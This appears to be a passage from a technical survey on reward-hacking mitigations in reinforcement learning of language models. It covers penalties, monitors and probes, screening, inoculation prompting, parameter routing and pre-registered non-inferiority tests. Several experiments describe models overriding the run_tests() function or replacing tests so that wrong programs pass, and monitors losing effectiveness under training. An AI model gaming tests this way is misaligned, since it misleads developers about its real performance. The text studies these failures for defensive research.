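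A researcher who measured only MMLU would have concluded that the length penalty was harmless. Studies of mitigations therefore need several held-out measures that cover the abilities and habits the mitigation might affect. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as well as correctness. Claiming that a mitigation causes no loss would then require a non-inferiority test on each performance measure.

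These measurements have to come from the trained model. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction will work, even if researchers know the true reward of every answer. In their proof, the answers, rewards and correction stay the same, but changing the reference model can change whether training with the correction raises true reward, lowers it, or shifts the model to a different bias.

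A review of 30 published methods for correcting reward biases found that five lowered true reward in at least one setting. Another 12 raised it, but the studies didn't check thoroughly for new biases. For the other 13, the studies didn't measure how the correction changed a trained model's true reward.

### Comparisons with a hack-free baseline

Most experiments on these conservative methods show a gain over a hacked model, the starting model or another mitigation. A few in the gradient regularisation study come closer to testing whether the mitigation lowers performance relative to a hack-free baseline. The researchers trained models on school mathematics problems with two versions of the reward. In one, a small language model judged whether the answer was correct, and the trained model could exploit this judge. In the other, a fixed rule compared the answer with the known solution. The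 table gives accuracy on test problems.

| Training | 0.5B, judge | 0.5B, rule | 1.5B, judge | 1.5B, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 20.7% | 52.1% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 44.2% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

If unpenalised training on the rule is the hack-free baseline, gradient regularisation with the judge achieved 77% of the attainable gain for the smaller model and 86% for the larger one, while the KL penalty achieved 43% and 51%. Gradient regularisation far outperformed unpenalised training on the judge at both sizes. The KL penalty did so only for the larger model, and its 3.5-point lead for the smaller one could easily be due to chance.

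The results with the rule show how much of the shortfall with the judge could come from reduced learning. With the rule, gradient regularisation improved accuracy by 4.1 points for the smaller model and 2.8 points for the larger one, so its shortfall with the judge probably comes from the judge's errors. The KL penalty reduced the smaller model's accuracy by 7.9 points. Based on three seeds per method, rough 90% intervals for the smaller model are 2.5 to 5.7 points for the gain from gradient regularisation and 6 to 10 points for the loss from the KL penalty. Gradient regularisation would pass a non-inferiority test with any margin on this model, because the whole interval for its gain is above zero.

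The comparison probably favours gradient regularisation. The researchers tried two learning rates for it and for unpenalised training, but they took the KL penalty's β of 0.05 from other experiments without tuning it. A smaller β might have reduced performance less.

Some reward hacking also occurred under the fixed rule, which gave up to 2 points for a correct answer and up to 3 for correct formatting. The unpenalised model focused on formatting at the expense of accuracy. Part of the gain from gradient regularisation may come from preventing this, and a better-designed reward might have produced a higher baseline.

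## Penalising, discarding or isolating detected hacks

Mitigations that act on detected hacks mostly leave the remaining answers alone, whereas conservative training restrains a model even while it solves the task honestly. The monitor that detects hacks may be a language model that reads each answer, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations. A monitor that flagged every hack and nothing else would not directly block any honest learning. Real monitors also flag honest answers, and these false alarms are the main drawback of acting on detected hacks.

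When a monitor flags an answer as a hack, developers can subtract a penalty from its reward, discard it (screening), or let it change only a set of added parameters that they delete after training (gradient routing). Inoculation prompting, in which developers ask the model for the hack during training, needs no monitor.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose a correct program earns 3 points, any valid program earns another 0.5, and the penalty for a flagged answer is 3 points. Suppose also that a model never hacks and solves the task in 20% of its attempts. If GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, correct answers score 2.5 standard deviations above wrong ones. A monitor that flags 10% of the model's answers at random adds noise to the rewards, which shrinks this gap to 2.0. If it flags 30%, the gap is 1.6. The model still learns to solve the task, but more slowly. False alarms that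 fall mostly on unusual correct programs do more lasting damage, because longer training doesn't make up for them.

Screening leaves the model with fewer answers to learn from, and false alarms do the most harm on problems where correct answers are rare. If a model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts, 56% of groups of 16 answers contain at least one correct answer. If a monitor discards 30% of honest answers at random, that share falls to 43%. For a problem the model solves in 20% of attempts, the share falls only from 97% to 91%.

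Developers can make a monitor less sensitive, but it then misses more hacks. Wong and colleagues tested a probe at three thresholds on a fixed set of answers. The last column is a calculation from their results. It gives the success rate above which honest attempts earn more on average than hacks, if the penalty equals the reward for a correct answer:

required success rate = 1 − (share of hacks flagged − share of honest answers flagged).

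| Threshold | Hacks flagged | Honest answers flagged | Required success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 13% | 0.8% | 88% |
| Middle | 51% | 9.6% | 59% |
| Lenient | 88% | 39.7% | 52% |

Few models solve hard problems that often. Wong and colleagues found that penalties did not reduce hacking when the monitor missed most hacks. At the middle threshold, doubling the penalty lowers the required success rate from 59% to 17%. But for a model that solves 20% of its attempts, the doubled penalty shrinks the gap between correct and wrong answers by 44%, while the original shrinks it by 19%. In the harshest setting Wong and colleagues tried, where the doubled penalty grew with the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended with the model giving almost no correct answers.

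### The Qwen3-4B benchmark

*Steering RL Training* compares penalties, screening and inoculation prompting on one small model, Qwen3-4B. The model writes Python programs to solve medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. The prompt names the function that will evaluate the program, run_tests(). If the answer defines its own run_tests(), that version replaces the real one, so a wrong program can pass. An answer counts as a hack if it passes its own tests but fails the real ones.

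Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. Without a mitigation, it discovered the loophole in every run, after about 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps. On 113 test problems, these trained models hacked in 79% of answers, and in another 14% they solved the problem but also replaced the tests. The hack-free baseline hacked in about 0% of answers. The benchmark used three seeds for each method.

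With perfect labels for hacks, both penalties and screening led to higher coding performance than the hack-free baseline (p < 0.01). The penalised models hacked in about 0% of answers and the screened models in 0.9%. Other runs replaced the perfect labels with labels that had 10% or 30% flipped at random, a probe, or Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. The judge caught about 85% to 95% of hacks, but only about half of its verdicts were right, so it flags about half of the honest answers from a model that rarely hacks. Models learned significantly less with the judge than with the probe or perfect labels, under both penalties and screening.

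Across the 15 runs with each method, monitor accuracy correlated with coding performance at 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties. With so few runs, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.55 to 0.94 and 0.39 to 0.91, so the difference between the correlations may be due to chance. The correlations also don't isolate the effect of false alarms. Monitors lost accuracy in runs where hacking spread, and hacking itself displaces learning, so missed hacks could explain part of the relationship.

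At the same monitor accuracy, screened models scored 2.3 percentage points higher than penalised ones (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). But screening may have prevented hacking less reliably. The hack rate rose above 20% in four of 15 screening runs and one of 15 penalty runs, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why a mitigation might beat the hack-free baseline

It is puzzling that the penalised models outperform the baseline, because a perfect penalty gives almost the same rewards as closing the loophole. A hack earns 3.5 points and loses 3, leaving 0.5, the same as a wrong program earns when there is no loophole. The penalty can't have taught the model much that the baseline's rewards did not.

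*Steering RL Training* suggests that the baseline model may have tried to override tests even without a loophole, or that hacking may be associated with poor reasoning in general. Neither clearly explains the penalised models' lead, since wrong programs earned the same reward in both versions. The prompts are a more likely cause, because only the loophole version mentioned a test function, which may have changed how the model wrote its programs. With three seeds, the lead could also be due to chance.

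In other experiments, a mitigation could beat the baseline by improving training in ways unrelated to hacking, as gradient regularisation seems to have done on mathematics problems. The baseline's reward may also have flaws of its own that the mitigation happens to correct. So a mitigated model can beat the baseline even if preventing hacks didn't improve its learning.

### What "not significantly lower" can show

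The benchmark counts a mitigation as successful if its hack rate is not significantly higher than the baseline's and its coding performance is not significantly lower, both at the 1% level. The test averages 30 scores for each problem (ten answers from each of three seeds), then compares the two methods across the 113 problems.

A stricter significance level makes this criterion easier to pass, because a loss must be larger to count as significant. Suppose the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of 15 points across problems. An average loss would be significant at the 5% level if it exceeded 2.8 points, but at the 1% level only if it exceeded 3.7. The starting model solved about 12% of the test problems. If the baseline reached 20%, a mitigation could lose 3.5 of the 8 points gained, or 44%, and still pass at the 1% level.

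The test also does not account for variation between training runs, so its results apply only to the models tested. The result for perfect labels is stronger than the others because a significant gain rules out an average loss for those models.

A claim of no loss would need a non-inferiority test instead. In this example, a margin of 1.6 points would preserve 80% of the 8-point gain. With 113 problems, the 90% interval would extend 2.3 points below zero even if the observed difference were zero and seeds made no difference. Bringing the interval within the margin would take about 240 problems. Separately, to keep seed variation within the margin, the standard deviation of the differences between paired runs must be below about 0.95 points with three seeds or 2.8 with ten. Accounting for both kinds of variation together would take more problems and seeds than either calculation alone suggests.

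*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a 2026 workshop paper by the same researchers, reports that the best methods performed comparably to hack-free training "without significant increase in reward hacking behavior". Having few runs also makes hack rates uncertain. If none of three runs hacks, the true share of runs that would hack could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

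### The same problem with ten seeds

Wong and colleagues repeated the coding experiment with ten seeds, 238 test problems and 400 training steps. Hacking developed in four of the ten runs with screening, even though the labels were perfect. If hacking develops in 40% of runs, a study with three seeds has a 22% chance of having no runs with hacking. The longer training may also have given hacking more time to develop.

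The failures occurred because an answer was labelled a hack only if its program was wrong, so correct programs that also replaced the test function stayed in the training data. Training kept rewarding the replacement of tests, and the model eventually did it with wrong programs too. A monitor that also flagged those correct programs would have raised more false alarms by the benchmark's definition but might have prevented more hacking.

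Wong and colleagues recommend sensitive monitors for this reason, even though they flag more of the honest answers. In the medical environment, they screened answers with a probe that had flagged 75% of hacks and 48% of honest answers in an earlier test. The share of hacks fell by 22.4 percentage points and performance by only 1.2. This suggests that screening can produce many false alarms without greatly reducing performance, but the comparison is with the unmitigated model, and the screened model also trained on easier problems.

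A monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how much it will reduce the model's true performance. On a fixed set of answers, two judges, Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1, were right about 86% and 85% of the time, and each flagged about 4% of honest answers. But the model solved 12.7% of test problems after training with the Qwen judge and 19.4% after training with the GLM judge. Training a model against a detector can also make the detector less effective.

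Wong and colleagues concluded from these experiments that no method fully prevented hacking without affecting performance. Their conclusion is less optimistic than the workshop paper's and is based on more seeds.

### Discounting suspicious answers

Wu and Tang's Advantage Modification reduces rewards by varying amounts instead of flagging answers. The further an answer's "shortcut" score is above its group's average, the larger the reduction. One version subtracts an amount that doesn't depend on the reward, and the other multiplies the reward by a factor.

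Even when a group contains no hacks, some answers will usually have shortcut scores above its average, so this design penalises them wrongly. Suppose a correct program earns 3.5 points and has a shortcut score one standard deviation above average. At the strength Wu and Tang used, the subtractive version lowers its reward to 1.5 and the multiplicative version lowers it to −1.6. For a wrong program with the same shortcut score that earns 0.5, the rewards fall to −1.5 and −0.2 respectively.

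Wu and Tang attribute the multiplicative version's better results to its focus on high-reward hacks. But it also penalises correct programs more heavily when they look suspicious. The runs without the loophole show its effect on honest learning more directly. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, and extends the earlier results for Phi-4-mini to more methods, a second model and HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems.

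| Method | Phi-4-mini, LeetCode | Phi-4-mini, HumanEval | Llama 3.2 3B, LeetCode | Llama 3.2 3B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 15.2 | 68.2 | 6.8 | 48.7 |
| Generation-time suppression | 12.6 | 65.2 | 6.6 | 51.2 |
| Penalty from a judge | 15.0 | 67.7 | 6.7 | 50.0 |
| Advantage Modification (subtractive) | 12.7 | 65.2 | 6.4 | 48.8 |
| Advantage Modification (multiplicative) | 15.0 | 67.8 | 6.8 | 50.6 |

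Wu and Tang conclude that every method leaves coding ability intact, but given the sampling variance they cite, the true losses could also be larger than the measured ones. If the LeetCode test had 238 problems, as in Wong and colleagues' study, the 90% interval for the difference between 12.6% and 15.2% would run from a loss of about 8 percentage points to a gain of about 3. Comparing the models problem by problem would probably narrow this interval.

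The same two methods scored lowest for Phi-4-mini on both tests, which makes it somewhat more likely that the trained models really differ. But the tables include no seed counts or intervals, so the low scores may come from unlucky runs. For Llama 3.2 3B, every method scored at least as high on HumanEval as training without a mitigation, so the loss is not consistent across the two models.

The multiplicative version and the judge penalty look the least harmful, with losses of at most 0.5 points in the table. The tables don't include the starting models' scores, so readers can't tell how much of the gain from training each loss represents. If Phi-4-mini had started at 12%, for example, the 2.6-point gap would be most of the gain from training.

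### Inoculation prompting

Developers use inoculation prompting to change what a model learns from hacking, rather than to prevent the hacking. They request the hack in the training prompt, so the model can earn rewards by following the request and is under less pressure to change how it behaves without one. They then remove the request and hope that the model stops hacking.

*Steering RL Training* tested several requests. One told the model that its sole objective was to pass the tests, another asked it to look for loopholes to help check the environment, and a third explained the loophole. Results varied greatly between runs. Once the request was removed, some models rarely hacked, while others hacked almost as much as with no mitigation. Combining the instruction to pass the tests with the explanation of the loophole gave the best protection but reduced coding performance the most.

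A likely reason for this drop in true performance is that the model keeps earning full reward without solving the problems, so hacking displaces learning just as it does without a mitigation. False alarms can't explain the drop, because no monitor acts on the answers. In Countdown-Code, inoculation also lowered true reward early in training, which only partly recovered.

An experiment by Ward and colleagues fits this explanation. When every prompt allowed hacks, Qwen3-8B trained on Countdown-Code performed worse with inoculation prompting than with their own method. When only half the prompts allowed hacks, the model could keep learning from the rest, and inoculation prompting matched their method on both hacking and task performance. Inoculation prompting may therefore reduce performance only slightly if most training tasks have no loophole.

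*Inoculation adapters improve upon inoculation prompting* describes a variant that replaces the request with a small set of added parameters, which carry the unwanted behaviour during training. This variant suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than prompting. But it could displace learning in the same way if the model still hacks throughout reinforcement learning.

### Confining hacks to removable parameters

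Ward and colleagues' own method, GRAFT, adds two sets of new parameters to each layer of the model, one to keep and one to delete. During training it works as follows:

1. The model writes answers with both sets active, and the scorer rewards them as usual.
2. Answers that the monitor does not flag update both sets.
3. Flagged answers update only the set to delete, at double strength.
4. In separate "anchor" training, the model works with only the set to keep, on tasks without the loophole.

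After training, developers delete the second set of parameters. Because the monitor never changes a reward, a false alarm doesn't discourage a correct answer, but it does prevent the remaining parameters from learning from that answer.

In Countdown-Code, the monitor detected only one kind of hack, in which the model replaced tests with trivial ones. After a first stage of fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning, the model hacked in 4.7% of answers. A penalty eliminated this kind of hack but left the model hacking in about 26% of answers. With GRAFT, the final hack rate was 1.6%, averaged over eight seeds, with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points.

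GRAFT also preserved a large gain in task performance. In Ward and colleagues' table, performance rose from 60.2% for the starting model to 79.2%, a gain of 19 points, although their text reports 16. Training the same added parameters without routing gave similar task performance but a hack rate of about 22%. Routing therefore seems to have removed most of the hacking while only slightly reducing learning.

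The comparison does not include a model trained on Countdown-Code with the loophole closed, so it cannot show what share of the attainable gain GRAFT achieved, or whether both versions lost some learning when the developers deleted the second set of parameters.

There is some evidence for that kind of loss. Useful skills can end up in the deleted parameters, because unflagged answers update both sets. When Ward and colleagues tested the trained model on other programming tasks, deletion lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points in four of the prompt formats. In six simple environments with a 135-million-parameter model, GRAFT reduced hacking more than the other methods did, but it often left task performance lower than a penalty did. Without anchor training, task performance fell almost to zero in two of those environments.

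GRAFT also leaves the incentive to hack in place during training. If the model with both sets active starts hacking on every problem, it never samples an honest solution that training could reinforce. This happened in a harder version of a sorting task, where a penalty performed slightly better because it made honest attempts more worthwhile.

Another experiment did include a version of the hack-free baseline, a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded solutions to command-line tasks. Half of the solutions were hacks, and the monitor had labelled only 20% of those. When a prompt asked the models to cheat, the GRAFT model never hacked on 99 test tasks, while the baseline hacked on about 30%. The two solved about the same share of tasks honestly, but with one seed and 99 tasks, a difference of up to about ten points could have gone unnoticed.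 Without the request to cheat, GRAFT solved fewer tasks than the version without routing, and hacking was rare with nearly all the methods.

Ward and colleagues list further limits. The monitors they used in reinforcement learning were simple rules with known blind spots, so the results may not apply to language-model judges. They chose environments in which penalties fail and did not measure how common such environments are. Their largest model trained with reinforcement learning had 8 billion parameters and gave a single answer to each prompt, so it is still unknown how well GRAFT preserves learning in larger models that act over many steps.

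## Training studies that set a margin in advance

Almost no experiment on reward-hacking mitigations has fixed a margin before training, so few can rule out a meaningful loss. A few training studies from 2026 did fix one. The most relevant tested a simple mitigation, replacing weak tests with stricter ones.

### Weak tests and stricter tests

MBPP is a set of short Python problems that researchers often use for reinforcement learning. Each problem comes with about three tests, and some wrong programs pass all of them. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 automatically generated tests per problem. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) used both sets of tests to measure how weak tests affect training.

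Zhang trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO in two groups of runs. The "leaky" runs rewarded the model for passing the original tests, and the "hardened" runs rewarded it for passing the extra tests instead. Everything else was the same, including the 250 training problems, the prompts, the five seeds and the 400 steps without a KL penalty. Identical prompts make this a cleaner comparison than the Qwen3-4B benchmark, where only the prompt for the version with the loophole mentioned a test function.

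Each trained model then wrote eight programs for each of 292 held-out problems, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests. Zhang scored all the programs with the extra tests.

The registered question was whether training on leaky tests reduces ability. Zhang set the margin at 1.5 percentage points before any pilot run. The hardened models scored 0.20 points higher than the models trained on leaky tests, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The upper end is below 1.5, so any loss from the leaky tests was smaller than the margin.

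The same interval implies, at one-sided 95% confidence, that stricter tests reduced the hardened models' true performance by at most about 0.42 points. Zhang registered only the opposite question, so this limit comes from reading the published interval after the fact.

The limit also depends on how the interval is calculated. Zhang tried six methods, which gave intervals with lower ends from −0.35 to −0.73. A t interval based on the five seeds runs from −0.61 to 1.00. All six intervals lie within ±1.5 points, so an equivalence test with that margin would also have passed. But Zhang notes that five seeds were too few to reliably detect a true difference between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

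Zhang repeated the experiment with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The upper bound on the loss from leaky tests was within the margin for both models, but on the MBPP problems alone, the Llama model's interval extended past the margin.

### Extra reward without extra ability

Training reward was 8.37 points higher in the leaky runs than in the hardened runs, although the models finished with nearly the same held-out performance.

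The leaky tests may have done little damage because the models didn't learn to exploit them more over time. The share of false passes (rewarded programs that failed the extra tests) did not grow during training. Zhang also sampled programs from the untrained models for 11 problems where false passes kept appearing. On nine of them, the wrong output typical of the trained models' false passes was at least as common among those of the untrained models. A search for deliberate hacks found none.

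The share of problems on which only wrong programs passed also didn't grow in new 800-step runs with the other two models, though a rise of four points could easily have gone undetected in the Llama runs. These results may not apply to a loophole such as editing the test file, which a model can come to exploit throughout a run instead of learning to solve the problems.

The small average difference could hide a loss on particular problems. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the starting model and recorded how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On the 47 held-out MBPP problems with such failures, the hardened models scored 1.60 points higher, with a 90% interval from 0.37 to 2.82. On the other 81, there was almost no difference.

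Zhang calls this analysis exploratory, because it was chosen after the results were known. Five problems account for 60% of the difference, and without them the interval includes zero. The DeepSeek model showed the opposite pattern, with the leaky runs 1.39 points ahead on these problems. The Llama model's result was in the same direction as the first but was too uncertain to confirm it. Leaky tests may therefore reduce performance on the problems where they leak, but these experiments don't establish this.

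Many of the suspect programs had no real error. Zhang used written rules that a person had approved to classify all 2,821 programs from the first model's runs that had earned reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. Of these, 47.6% contained a real error (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). The others failed for reasons such as a mistake in the extra tests, an invalid input or a time limit. In one problem, the task is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a string. The correct answer for "Aaa" is 1, but the extra tests list it as 0, and 48 of that problem's 102 tests contain the same kind of mistake. The share with real errors was 45.4% for the deepseek model and 62.8% for the Llama model, whose programs Zhang had checked less thoroughly.

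### A wide margin and a shared yardstick

Zhang's 1.5-point margin was wide compared with the models' gains from training. Training raised the first model's scores by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, or about 2 points overall. A mitigation could remove three quarters of that gain and still pass the test.

The interval limits the possible loss more tightly than the margin does. A loss of 0.42 points would be about a fifth of the gain, and a loss of 0.73, the most conservative of the six limits, would be more than a third. So stricter tests probably preserved most of what the model would otherwise have learned, but the experiment can't show that they preserved nearly all of it.

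The measure of true performance was also not fully held out, because the extra tests used to score every model had supplied the reward for the hardened runs. The problems were new, but a hardened model could still benefit from habits that suit those tests, including the tests' mistakes. This bias would exaggerate the harm from leaky tests, so it makes Zhang's registered conclusion safer. It could also hide a loss in performance caused by the stricter tests, so the 0.42-point limit is less certain.

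Zhang partly checked for this by rescoring the DeepSeek and Llama models' programs, this time requiring them to pass both sets of tests. The difference between leaky and hardened runs changed by at most about 0.1 points. Zhang could not rescore the first model's programs because they had not been kept.

All three models have 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the problems are short. Stricter tests also differ from a KL penalty because they change which answers earn reward without limiting how far the model can move from its starting point. The result is encouraging for developers who repair their scorers, but it provides little evidence about conservative training.

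### Correcting examples of reward hacking

*Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) set margins for a mitigation in supervised fine-tuning. In the main experiments, training models on bad medical advice also made them give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Epifano compared deleting some of the bad examples with correcting their answers.

Epifano instead fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on 605 examples of reward hacking and 605 harmless ones, with three seeds. A language-model judge scored the model's answers to 150 new tasks from 0 to 100 for hacking. The average score rose from 20.9 before training to 63.5 after.

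Deleting a quarter of the hacking examples before training lowered the score by 0.2 points. Replacing them with honest answers to the same prompts lowered it by a further 21.0 points (95% interval 7.9 to 34.0). This difference was statistically significant (p = 0.020), but the plan also required it to exceed 21.3 points, half of the original increase. Epifano therefore reported the result as unresolved.

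Answer quality was 14.7 points higher with replacement than with deletion (95% interval 7.5 to 21.9). Replacement therefore passed the non-inferiority test on task performance, and it would have passed with any margin because the whole interval is above zero. A related experiment retrained a model already damaged by bad medical advice and used a margin of 5 points. Training on corrections also passed, with an interval from 1.2 to 28.4 points above training on ordinary chat.

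Epifano's equivalence margin for the hacking score, ±21.3 points, was much too wide to support a claim of no effect. Two methods could count as equivalent even if one removed nearly half of the hacking that the training examples had caused and the other removed none. The non-inferiority result also compares two models that had both trained on hacking examples, so it doesn't show how either compares with a model trained on clean data.

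Multiple-choice questions did not reveal the damage in the medical experiments, as in Lamparth and colleagues' length-penalty experiment. The fine-tuned models' overall scores on several sets of these questions stayed within one point of the original model's. But when a judge rated the models' written medical advice, the original model scored 93 and the models trained on the unedited data scored 40 or less.

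### Equivalence tests in reinforcement learning

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, used equivalence tests in a much larger set of reinforcement learning experiments. In 1,668 runs on mathematics problems, they asked whether models learn more from dense rewards, which give credit to individual steps of a solution, than from a reward for the final answer alone. The runs did not concern reward hacking, and the main experiments had no KL penalty.

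Before each study, the researchers wrote down its main comparisons and a margin of ±2 points, or ±1 in a few cases. They kept these plans in their own files instead of a public registry, but later released them with dated amendments. Runs with the same seed shared prompts, so each seed gave a paired difference.

The table compares four dense rewards with ordinary GRPO. The first two use a critic, a small model that predicts from a partial solution whether the final answer will be correct. The other two estimate this by sampling several ways to finish the solution.

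| Dense reward | Seeds | Difference (95% interval) | Conclusion with a ±2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic, credit for each step | 24 | −0.4 (−1.2 to 0.3) | Equivalent |
| Critic, subtracted from the final reward | 24 | +0.7 (0.2 to 1.2) | A real gain, within the margin |
| Sampling, four updates per batch | 8 | −1.1 (−1.7 to −0.4) | A real loss, within the margin |
| Sampling, one continuation per step | 8 | −1.1 (−2.8 to 0.5) | Inconclusive |

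The two sampling methods had the same average loss, but the researchers reached different conclusions about them because one method's results varied much more between seeds. They described the difference for that method as neither significant nor shown to lie within the margin, rather than reporting no loss.

The results of these studies also depended heavily on what was held equal between the method and the baseline. One sampling reward finished 1.5 points ahead of ordinary GRPO after the same number of updates, but 7.8 points behind after the same training time and 14.3 points behind after generating the same number of tokens. In another study, doubling the baseline's learning rate raised its accuracy by 1.9 points, about as much as the tested method had gained. An apparent gain in six seeds did not reappear in 18 new ones.

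### The nearest tests of a KL penalty

No published study appears to have used a margin fixed in advance to compare training with and without a KL penalty. The closest experiment is in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026), which trained web agents with GRPO, some with a KL coefficient (β) of 0.05 or 0.10. Four of the five best configurations were equivalent, within ±5 points, to the supervised model that training started from.

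This does not show that the penalty was harmless. One of the equivalent agents, trained with a β of 0.10, had exactly the same result as the supervised model in every test episode, so reinforcement learning had added nothing measurable. We would also expect this if the penalty were too strong. Reward hacking was close to zero in all the runs, so the penalty had little to prevent.

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, registered an equivalence test for another form of conservative training, direct preference optimization with an added term that kept the preferred answers probable. The test compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after this training on three tasks involving financial filings, using eight seeds and a margin of ±5 points.

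Accuracy fell by 0.55 points on extracting details from a filing, which passed the test. It fell by 3.52 points on writing tool calls, which did not pass, and by 30 points on sorting requests into five categories. Every run included the added term, so the results don't show whether the term increased or reduced these losses.

### A protocol for testing a KL penalty

A direct test of a KL penalty needs four kinds of run, with the same starting model, prompts and seeds.

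| | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| **Loophole open** | Shows whether the model learns to hack | Shows how the mitigation works in practice |
| **Loophole closed** | Hack-free baseline | Shows how much learning the penalty blocks |

Researchers would register two comparisons. The first, lost learning, is the penalised model's score minus the unpenalised model's score when the loophole is closed. The second, total shortfall, is the score of the penalised model trained with the loophole open minus the score of the hack-free baseline. Researchers could claim that the penalty causes no meaningful loss only if both comparisons pass a non-inferiority test, so the 5% error rate needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

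Researchers can use pilot runs to find the smallest β that prevents hacking, then fix it before the main experiment. They should tune the learning rate with equal effort for each kind of run, and report the final KL divergence as well as β.

**Measuring true performance.** No run should train on the checker that supplies the final scores. With tests like Zhang's, this means writing a third set for evaluation and checking it against programs known to be correct. The checker should also accept harmless changes in format. At one point in Yuan's training runs, extraction accuracy was 62% under exact matching but 99% when answers such as "Item 1" and "1" counted as the same. The plan should also require the hack-free baseline to improve clearly on the starting model, to guard against using a measure that can't detect the relevant learning.

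A reasonable margin is a fifth of the gain from hack-free training, as estimated in the pilot runs. The margin should be published, with a date, before the main runs begin. The figures below assume a gain of 10 points, which gives a margin of 2 points.

**Choosing the number of seeds.** The intervals published by Zhang and by Singh and colleagues imply that differences between paired runs had standard deviations of roughly 0.8 to 2 points. A small pilot can easily underestimate this variation. In *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026), Knopov and Shvai therefore suggest planning with an upper confidence limit on the pilot's variance instead of the estimated variance. In one of their examples, two runs per method gave about a 3% chance of showing equivalence, and reaching an 80% chance took 12 runs per method even if the methods were identical.

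Suppose five pilot pairs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, with an 80% upper confidence limit of about 2.3. At that upper limit, with a 2-point margin and no true loss, each comparison needs about 14 pairs for 90% power, which gives at least an 80% chance that both comparisons pass. Four kinds of run with 14 seeds each make 56 runs. If the penalty actually lowers the score by one point, each kind of run needs nearly 50 seeds.

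Each seed gives one difference in true performance between training with and without the mitigation, averaged over the held-out problems and measured at a step fixed in advance. Each test passes or fails on the 90% interval across seeds. Researchers should then recompute the interval while resampling both problems and seeds, to see whether the result depends on a few problems. Yuan required the intervals across seeds and across problems to pass, and the tool-call task failed on the interval across problems.

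The plan should include a separate test on problems that the starting model rarely solves, where a KL penalty is most likely to reduce performance. The researchers should also count the runs that hacked. Even if none of 14 penalised runs hacks, the true hacking rate could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence.

The possible results support different conclusions.

| Result | What researchers could conclude |
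|---|---|
| The hack-free baseline barely improves on the starting model | Nothing about the penalty, because there was little learning to lose |
| Both intervals lie above −2 | Any loss from this β is smaller than two points |
| Lost learning passes, but the interval for total shortfall lies below −2 | The penalty blocks little learning on the clean task, but the model still falls well short when the loophole is open |
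| The interval for lost learning lies below −2 | The penalty itself reduces true performance by more than two points |
| Either interval includes −2 | That comparison is inconclusive, and researchers can't claim that there was no meaningful loss |
| Unpenalised runs don't hack when the loophole is open | The experiment can measure lost learning, but not whether the penalty prevents hacking |

These conclusions apply to the model, task and β in the experiment. To test several values of β, researchers can register an order from weakest to strongest, test them in that order and stop at the first that fails, which keeps the overall error rate at 5%.

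Even if the penalty passes both tests, researchers also need to compare the penalised run with the unpenalised run's best checkpoint to show that the penalty is worth using. They can choose that checkpoint on one half of the held-out problems and test it on the other half.

Some runs should continue for twice as many steps, to test whether a loss in performance is permanent or only a delay in learning. Singh and colleagues found that a 1.9-point lead from better choice of training problems shrank to 0.5 points when they doubled the training budget. Their runs took less than one GPU-hour each on average, so an experiment with 56 similar runs would need about 50 GPU-hours. Large models that act over many steps would need many more.
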